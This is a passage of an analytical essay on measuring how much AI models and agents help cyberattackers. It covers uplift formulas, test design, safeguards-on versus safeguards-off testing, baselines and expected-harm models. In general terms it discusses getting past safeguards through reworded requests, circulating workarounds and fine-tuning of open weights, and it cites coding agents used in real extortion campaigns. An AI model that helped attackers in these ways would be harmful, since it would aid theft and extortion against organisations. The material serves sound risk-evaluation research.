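The most AI can save in any phase is that phase's share of the attack's total cost. If AI halved the cost of weaponization, the average attack would become about 18% cheaper, while making installation free would save only 3%. These figures are rough because only one or two experts made the original estimates for each attack. SolarWinds alone raised the average share for actions on objectives from 11% to 18%.

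The shares are a reasonable starting point for the state team, whose members resemble the specialist in the survey. They could mislead an evaluator about the extortionist, because a hard step may stop him altogether rather than just slow him down. A novice who can't manage installation gets no further, even if that step would take an expert little effort.

For a novice, it is better to look for the step at which most people fail. Suppose an attack has four steps and a novice's chances of completing them are 90%, 10%, 60% and 80%, so he completes the whole attack about 4% of the time. If AI raised his chance at the second step to 50%, he would succeed about 22% of the time. If it made the first step certain instead, he would succeed only about 5% of the time.

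The bottleneck may also come after the break-in. In the Artex cryptocurrency campaign, agents found serious weaknesses but the attacker earned nothing. A test that ends when the agent enters the network can't show whether the extortionist would get paid. The state team may find it harder to stay hidden than to break in, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI evaluations often neglect evasion and long-term access.

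### The task and the setting

Goemans and colleagues set a demanding standard for a proxy task: if the model fails it, the scenario should be of no concern. To meet this standard, the task has to resemble the real step or predict success at it, and evaluators need to know how well people at each skill level do without the model. They warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly. Outside experts could reduce that risk by approving the tasks before anyone runs the model on them.

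*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes capture-the-flag tests as invaluable for judging whether a model can create new or expert-level attacks and whether it would change attackers' techniques. The tests seem much better suited to the first question. Techniques change only if attackers adopt the model and find it useful on real targets, and a capture-the-flag score can't show whether they will.

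If the concern is that AI makes attacks easier or less expensive, the test should measure by how much. Rodriguez and colleagues propose four measures: how long the task takes compared with a person without AI, how reliably the model completes it, how much knowledge the user needs, and how easily the model can repeat it against other targets. However, their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash mainly give the share of puzzles it solved when allowed at most 30 commands per puzzle. It's hard to tell from those results how much time or money an attacker would save.

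For the state team, evaluators should measure how many expert-days the model saves, because the team could probably complete many of the steps without it. Success rates are more useful for assessing the threat from the extortionist, who would almost always fail without help.

The next choice is the setting. Goemans and colleagues describe three: an agent working alone, an agent with a person who can give hints or adjust its software, and a human trial. They recommend agent tests even when the worry is about human attackers, because a technically skilled person could build an agent that achieves more than they could by chatting with the model. This argument now also applies to the extortionist, because he can get a ready-made coding agent. The test for his case should start by giving an agent a plain request, then check whether real novices can use the agent.

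For the state team, evaluators should test a supervised agent, with experts stepping in when it gets stuck. They should record each intervention and, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, vary the amount of help to find the minimum the agent needs to succeed. An agent that needs one hint from an ordinary IT worker is useful to far more attackers than one that needs ten hints from a specialist.

### The budget

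The extortionist's $1,000 has to cover all expenses, including subscriptions and failed attempts. Nobody will spend $10 million on a routine evaluation to imitate the state team, so evaluators should test several smaller budgets and check whether results are still improving at the largest one.

How the money is spent also matters. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* distinguishes computing power used to improve an agent before an attack from computing power used during it. It also distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program on their own computer, from those that keep the effects of earlier attempts, such as a live network.

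The state team could therefore practice extensively and still get only one try at the ministry. Evaluators could imitate this by improving the agent on practice networks and then scoring its first attempt on a new one. Even a small amount of computing can help. The eight hours on one chip in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* raised an agent's success rate on one set of puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting level.

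The extortionist has no network to practice on, but he doesn't need to attack any particular victim. A test for this threat should give the agent one attempt at each of many small networks, because repeated attempts at one network would measure only how well the agent handles that network's peculiarities.

### Safeguards on or off

Evaluators should switch safeguards off when measuring what a model can do, because they may otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation run without the classifiers (automatic filters) used in the public product. The evaluation allowed network access only through an internal service for downloading software.

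For the extortionist, who is an ordinary customer, the main test should use the public product with its safeguards on, including any monitoring that might close his account during the attack. Testers should be free to reword refused requests and try workarounds that are already circulating, as he would. They should then repeat the test with safeguards off. If the agent succeeds 12% of the time with safeguards and 60% without them, most of the protection comes from the safeguards, and the developer knows how much of that protection it could lose if a new workaround spread.

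Testing the state team's open-weight model with its safeguards on would reveal very little, because the team can remove them. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing such a model should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI did this by training gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, in an environment where it could act as an agent, to make it as capable as possible.

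The modified model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's High threshold for cyber risk. This is stronger evidence than a test of the unmodified model, because OpenAI used its own advanced training methods. But a state might have better training data. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a private database of vulnerabilities. Attackers can also keep improving their scaffolds after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. A developer should therefore want an open-weight model to fall well below a threshold, because later improvements might push a model that is just below the threshold over it.

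### The baseline

A baseline should represent what the actor could do without the new model. For the extortionist, that means novices with a search engine and free tools. The state team already has experts, private software and other open-weight models, so its baseline should include all three.

OpenAI made part of this comparison for biology when it released gpt-oss. It tested other open-weight models and found that, on most evaluations, at least one already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. The same comparison makes sense for hacking, but comparing each release only with the models already available can hide a gradual increase in risk. If five releases in a row each add 4 percentage points to an attacker's success rate, no single increase may look serious, but together they add 20 points. Developers should therefore also keep a fixed baseline without AI.

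In their template, Goemans and colleagues sort actors into seven tiers. A model uplifts an actor if it lets that actor perform as well as someone in a higher tier, for instance if the data analyst reaches the level of a person with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity. This definition is easy to understand and works well enough for the extortionist. However, no model could uplift a well-resourced nation state, because it is already in the highest tier. The definition also excludes a model that helps a gang launch ten times as many attacks at the same level of skill. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this second gap and call for a framework that also covers the scale and frequency of attacks.

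### Deciding what the results will mean

The last step is to write down, before anyone sees the results, what each possible result would support. Zhang compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers and economists file before a trial. He proposes a public registry in which developers would record the attacker they have in mind, with a date, before testing.

The plan needs numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one developer's threshold of "material uplift" for having none. In the extortionist example, suppose novices succeed 5% of the time without AI. A developer might commit to the following plan for the agent test with safeguards on. The percentages are only examples, and the right ones depend on how much harm an attack would do.

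| Agent's result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Succeeds in at least 40% of runs | Treat the uplift as material without waiting for a human trial |
| Succeeds in 10–40% of runs | Run a trial in which novices use the agent |
| Succeeds in under 10% of runs, but often with one or two hints | Run a trial with people who could supply those hints |
| Nearly always fails, even with hints | Treat delegation as a low risk for now, and retest after any major improvement in the model or scaffold |

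For the state team, the developer could treat a saving of a quarter of the expert time spent on the bottleneck as material. It shouldn't average the time saved with a puzzle score or a cyber range result. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* warns that such measures complement each other but don't share a common scale.

### When an agent can stand in for a human trial

The first row of the plan lets the developer skip the human trial, which is justified if a novice can simply hand the job to the agent. In that case,

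**uplift ≥ agent's success rate − novice's unaided success rate**

If the agent succeeds 60% of the time and the novice 5%, the uplift is at least 55 percentage points. It could be higher if some novices can help the agent when it gets stuck. Both rates must refer to the same task and measure of success.

This is a minimum for what novices could gain by using the agent sensibly. A trial would find a smaller uplift if some of them interrupted the agent or insisted on a worse plan. Any uncertainty in the agent's score also makes the estimate uncertain. If the 60% came from six successes in ten runs, the 95% interval for the success rate starts at about 26%, which would support an uplift of only 21 points.

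Novices also have to be able to use the agent as the evaluators did. This table shows how the 55 points change when each of the five most important conditions fails. The numbers are invented, and novices who can't use the agent have only their own 5% chance.

| Condition | Example of failure | Minimum uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The public can't use the model | 0 points |
| Money | The novice can afford only shorter runs, which succeed 30% of the time | 25 points |
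| Setup | One novice in five can't get the agent working | 44 points |
| Target choice | Only one firm in ten has a weakness like those in the test | 5.5 points |
| Safeguards | They stop four novices in five | 11 points |

*Access.* The attacker must be able to use the tested model. This isn't always the case, because developers often test models before release or offer them only to selected customers. Sperisen and colleagues' retest met this condition because it used publicly available models. A test of Claude Mythos Preview would not have met it at the time, because Anthropic had restricted access to that model. Attackers can gain access suddenly when a developer releases a model or someone steals a copy.

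The *money* condition fails when evaluators spend far more than the actor could. OpenAI let GPT-6 Astra use up to 64 subagents in some tests, which the extortionist might be unable to afford. Sperisen and colleagues' retest cost less than $20 in fees, so money was no obstacle there.

*Setup.* Some novices may struggle to install or run the agent, though Sperisen and colleagues see this barrier falling quickly. The user also has to recognise whether the attack has worked, which the operator of the Artex cryptocurrency campaign apparently couldn't rely on his agents to do.

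In most tests, evaluators choose a target they know has a weakness, whereas a novice has to find a suitable victim or let the agent find one. A novice who can afford to try many firms may succeed despite a low success rate per firm, so evaluators should also estimate the chance of at least one success within the novice's budget.

*Safeguards.* A test of safeguards should measure the share of persistent users they stop, which may be much lower than the share of users who ever meet a refusal. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, but many could continue after a few follow-ups.

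An agent test can replace the human trial when the minimum uplift still exceeds the developer's limit after allowing for these conditions and for chance. Suppose the agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, so its true success rate is probably at least 50%, and four in five novices can set it up. If the other conditions hold, the minimum uplift is about 36 points. A developer whose limit is 20 points would then have little need for a human trial before acting.

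This method still needs a human baseline, but a rough one is often enough. Even if novices succeeded 20% of the time unaided instead of 5%, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would still raise their success rate by at least 40 percentage points. Evaluators could test one control group and compare several models against it, as long as the tasks and the ordinary tools stayed the same.

For the state team, the formula may not give a useful answer. If its experts succeed 70% of the time unaided and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the minimum uplift is −10 points. This doesn't mean the agent would harm them, because they can ignore it when it doesn't help. They might gain a lot by giving it only the steps it does well, so their test needs to include human supervision of the agent.

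### What a failure leaves open

An agent's failure is much weaker evidence than its success. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance at each of the first nine steps of an attack but always fails the tenth, so it scores zero. A person with a 50% chance at every step would complete the attack alone about once in 1,000 attempts. If the agent did the first nine steps and she did the tenth, they would succeed about 32% of the time, an uplift of about 31 percentage points.

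Liu and colleagues estimate uplift from agents' puzzle scores, and the same asymmetry applies. A novice could probably have delegated any puzzle that an agent solved, but when an agent fails, we learn much less about how much it could help a person.

A chatbot trial may find no uplift because participants couldn't turn advice into a working attack, but an agent would do most of that work for them. The clearest example is RAND's retest, in which agents solved challenges that nearly all participants in the original trial had failed with chatbots. Before relying on a null result, a developer should check that the trial was large enough and that participants had the kind of tool attackers would use.

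Evaluators can partly fill the first gap by restarting a failed agent just after the step that stopped it. If the agent then finishes the attack, they should ask which actors could do the step it failed. If it also fails at the next step and the one after, a person would have to do much more of the work, so large uplift is less likely.

### Do strong agents make human trials unnecessary?

If an agent can reliably complete an attack from a one-line request, there is little point in recruiting 150 novices to attempt the same attack with a chatbot. A long trial of that kind would mostly measure a way of using AI that a sensible attacker could avoid. Agent tests are also faster and cheaper.

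But the agent's score doesn't measure how many novices would get it running, give up after a refusal or believe a false report of success. Aguirre and colleagues recommend making studies of people working with AI a standard part of cyber assessments. The reason for that advice still holds after the success of agents a month later, though that success changes which studies are worth running.

For the extortionist, a useful study could be small. Researchers could give 50 novices the same goal and a public coding agent with its safeguards on, and record where each person stops. If 40 got the agent working properly, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 69% to 91%. With the 60% and 5% success rates used earlier, the minimum uplift would be between 38 and 50 points. The study would need no new control group if an earlier one had attempted the same task. The comparison would then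 not be randomised, but differences between recruits are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Trials with skilled people become more important as agents improve. A developer deciding whether to restrict a model to verified security professionals needs to know how much those professionals gain from it, and how much a hostile expert would gain by getting through the checks. An agent's score doesn't measure either gain when the experts would often succeed without the model. Researchers would have to compare experts with and without the model on tasks hard enough that both the people and the agent sometimes fail.

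## How can test results be turned into estimates of harm?

Two models with the same test score can do very different amounts of harm. One might be expensive to run and help with an attack that few criminals attempt, while the other is cheap and helps with a type of fraud that thousands of people already commit. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a test score alone whether a model has reached a threshold based on expected harm, such as Google DeepMind's.

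### The gap between capability and risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a full risk assessment requires identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. A benchmark's developer identifies the hazard by choosing a hacking task. The model's score on that task provides only part of the estimate of how often the hazard will occur, though researchers often treat it as direct evidence of risk. The score doesn't measure whether attackers would use the model or how much damage they would do with it.

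An attacker might adopt an AI tool for any of four suggested reasons: it cuts costs, reaches many more targets, needs little expertise or evades defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before.

Researchers have previously misjudged whether attackers would adopt a technique. Since 2013 they have written thousands of papers on adversarial examples, images altered so that an AI system misreads them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to a striking lack of documented cases in which attackers harmed a working system with the mathematically optimised images these papers study. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

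Phishing is their other example. Language models write convincing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023. An industry group's count fell suddenly in 2023 after Freenom stopped giving away web domains. A lack of cheap domains may therefore have limited phishing more than a lack of good writing. Some scammers may prefer implausible emails, because only the most gullible people reply to them.

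Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three chat models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 100 neutrally worded questions that an attacker might ask during an operation. The models complied with 90–99% of the requests and answered 33–55% correctly. Despite the high compliance, the researchers rated the risk as moderate, because an attacker would need technical knowledge to use the answers and would save some time but could not attack on a much larger scale.

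That verdict was reasonable for chatbots, and RAND's later trial broadly supports it, since almost nobody completed the harder attack chains. But attackers no longer have to use a chatbot. The researchers wrote that agents often took custom scaffolding and immense skill to build, whereas RAND's retest used an ordinary commercial coding agent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used a coding agent in 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000.

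The evidence on phishing has also changed, though less clearly. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) cites reported increases of 135% in social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) and 260% in voice phishing since people adopted ChatGPT. Other changes could have caused some of these increases.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework has held up better than their conclusion. They warned that the risk would rise considerably if somebody released an open-source tool that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. Anthropic has since reported public attack frameworks that come close to doing so.

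### A formula for expected harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to calculate the parts that a capability score leaves out. Their formula is

**expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success**

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combine the first two factors into a single number of attempts. They multiply the result by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes a similar formula for safety benchmarks in general. The formula multiplies a test's failure rate by prevalence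 and severity, and is meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, each for a particular attacker, target and method. The attackers range from an amateur, who diverts invoice payments, to a top state team, which spies on a weapons contractor. The others steal data, sell access to networks, flood websites with traffic, hold companies to ransom or sabotage power utilities.

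For each risk model, the researchers reviewed the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue Anthropic used to classify its banned accounts, and kept those whose failure would stop the attack. They then multiplied together the probabilities of completing each remaining tactic.

One risk model concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, the researchers assume ten gangs of about ten people, each making 200 attempts a year. A gang has a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of then running its malicious code and a 70% chance of then gaining higher privileges. After the remaining steps, its chance of completing the attack is 6.4%. Each success costs the victim an average of about $0.8 million, made up of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The expected harm is therefore

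10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated that these figures imply an income of about $210,000 a year per gang member before costs, which they considered plausible. This check could expose an absurd success rate or ransom, but it wouldn't expose an error in the number of gangs, such as if there were really 20.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

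The researchers estimated the effect of AI using two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They tied each factor in a risk model to one benchmark. For example, they tied the chance of getting into a network to BountyBench, because its tasks include exploiting services exposed to the internet.

Researchers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty. They then asked experts to imagine an AI model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, and to estimate attackers' chance of getting in with that model's help. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two.

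Nine human experts did this for the ransomware model just described, then discussed their answers online and revised them. That model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight models. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of possible losses.

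The method also has to place a real AI model in the difficulty ranking, and this step can badly misrepresent what the model can do. The best result on BountyBench came from an OpenAI coding agent that found five of the 47 flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, which add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest flaws add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. It had found only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The experts were therefore estimating the effects of a model quite unlike the one tested.

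The benchmarks also have little to do with some parts of an attack. The researchers tied ransom negotiation to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an attacker could encrypt the victim's files. Several of the human experts found it hard to infer anything about negotiation from a puzzle score.

### What the risk models estimated

With the AI capabilities of late 2025, expected harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine risk models. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing. The estimates were even higher for a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task. Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and that no single factor explained most of the increase across all the risk models.

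The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' stated reasons were that attackers would lack the infrastructure for many more attempts and would fear detection by the police. Those reasons may hold for people using an assistant, but they are harder to reconcile with the later Artex campaigns, in which agents pursued hundreds of objectives with almost no human direction.

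AI reduced the expected harm in two risk models, one of espionage by the top state team and one of ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, the tools of 2025 might slow attackers down or mislead them. This is a weak reason to expect less espionage, because a state team can stop using a tool that gets in its way. The researchers also identified a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some very large losses from the average.

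The uncertainty is enormous even within one risk model. These are the simulated experts' estimates of yearly harm from ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

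The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. Multiplying several uncertain numbers often produces ranges this wide. If each of four factors could be four times too high or too low, and the errors were independent, their product could be about 16 times too high or too low, a 256-fold range.

The human experts estimated much larger increases for the same risk model, in some cases more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

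### A lower success rate and more harm

A simple example shows how the factors interact. All the numbers are invented, including a harm of $50,000 per success.

| Case | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Successes | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 10 | 2% | 20 | $1 million |
| Human uplift | 150 | 10 | 4% | 60 | $3 million |
| Autonomous use | 100 | 200 | 1% | 200 | $10 million |

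In the human uplift case, AI brings in 50 new attackers and doubles everyone's success rate, so the harm triples. In the autonomous case, each attempt is half as likely to succeed as it was without AI, but agents let each attacker make 20 times as many attempts. This throughput uplift outweighs the lower success rate, so the total harm rises tenfold. An evaluator who compared only the success rates might wrongly conclude that the agents made attackers less dangerous.

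Autonomous attacks might do less damage each, perhaps because agents mostly break into small, neglected websites. The two kinds of AI use do equal harm when

200 × harm per autonomous success = 60 × harm per assisted success

so autonomous use does more harm in total unless each success does less than 30% as much harm as in the uplift case. If an assisted attack costs the victim $50,000, the break-even point is $15,000.

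This comparison is more robust than either total. If the true number of attackers were twice the evaluator's estimate in both cases, both totals would double and the break-even point would still be 30%. The break-even point would change if agents also attracted new attackers, but this example assumes they don't.

### What the calculation leaves out

*Defenders also use AI.* Murray and colleagues left this out of their first risk models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Guo and colleagues argue that attackers will probably gain more in the short term, but that the balance could eventually shift towards defenders, for instance if developers gave them earlier access to new models. In the example, if defences stopped 70% of the 200 autonomous attacks that would otherwise succeed, without affecting the assisted ones, 60 autonomous attacks would still succeed. Faster security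 updates might do this if the agents mostly exploited known flaws.

*Detection* can end an attacker's campaign. Suppose each attempt carries a 1% chance that the police or a hosting company will stop the attacker for the rest of the year. Someone planning 200 attempts would make about 87 on average, so the autonomous case would produce about 87 successes instead of 200. Successes in the uplift case would fall only from 60 to 57, because each attacker plans just ten attempts. The break-even point would rise from 30% to about 66%. Tests on ranges without defenders can't measure these detection rates.

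Making money from a break-in can be harder than breaking in. The Artex cryptocurrency campaign, for example, earned nothing. The experts in the ransomware study said that gangs need a credible reputation, and that the group LockBit asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. But a victim's losses don't depend only on what the attacker earns. In the ransomware baseline, recovery accounts for about 80% of the harm, so most of the damage would remain even if nobody paid a ransom. Poor earnings would reduce harm mainly by discouraging attackers from trying again.

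*Correlated failures* make the average misleading. Suppose all 20,000 autonomous attempts in the example depend on a flaw in the same program. In 19 years out of 20, companies fix the flaw in time and every attempt fails. In the other year, 20% of the attempts succeed. The average is still 200 successes a year, but any given year has either none or 4,000. A government preparing for emergencies would care more about the chance of a year with 4,000 successes than about the average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such extreme losses poorly.

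Steps within an attack can also be correlated. Suppose an attack has nine steps, and the attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step against the careless half of companies and a 10% chance against the careful half. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the nine averages gives an overall success rate of 0.2%. The true rate is about 19%, nearly all from careless companies. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. This avoids the error if the experts answer correctly, but they have to consider which companies would still be vulnerable after each step. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores correlation between stages.

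Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. They left safeguards out of the calculation because determined attackers could get around most of them at the time, but strong safeguards would lower the estimates.

### Can expert estimates bear this weight?

Of the 43 human experts invited, nine accepted, and their answers had some obvious problems. One, who apparently ignored the baseline, gave an estimate with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's gave wide ranges to reflect this, but others didn't.

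The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but that could just be because five versions of the same model give similar answers. Their estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. They also sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI. Close agreement with the humans wouldn't show that either group was right, because nobody has data linking benchmark scores to the outcomes of real attacks.

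The baseline is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about 3% of the central estimate. A model that added $1 billion of harm a year would raise the $500 billion total by 0.2%, far too little to detect in such data, so an expected-harm threshold of that size would be very hard to check against actual harm after a release. The researchers describe their other inputs, including attack volumes and success probabilities, as illustrative assumptions.

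These estimates are useful mainly for showing what a decision to release a model depends on, and are too weak to be the only basis for it. In the example of uplift and autonomous use, the evaluator needs to know whether an autonomous break-in does at least 30% as much harm as an assisted one, and could investigate that using insurance claims or incident reports. Publishing the numbers also lets critics dispute a particular assumption, such as the limit on attempts per attacker, which is harder when a developer only calls the risk "moderate".

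Evaluators can replace some of the guesses with measurements. An uplift trial can measure the change in success at one step, and developers' records can show how many targets an agent attacks in a week. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another, partly because researchers can update them as they get this kind of evidence. Murray and colleagues used one for each of their risk models.

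Some guesswork will remain because, as the researchers point out, nobody can run a realistic trial with a top state espionage team or test a model that doesn't exist yet. Their method can produce estimates for future models, but only up to the hardest task in each benchmark. Once AI models solve every task, the method gives them all the same estimate, even if later ones are far more dangerous.
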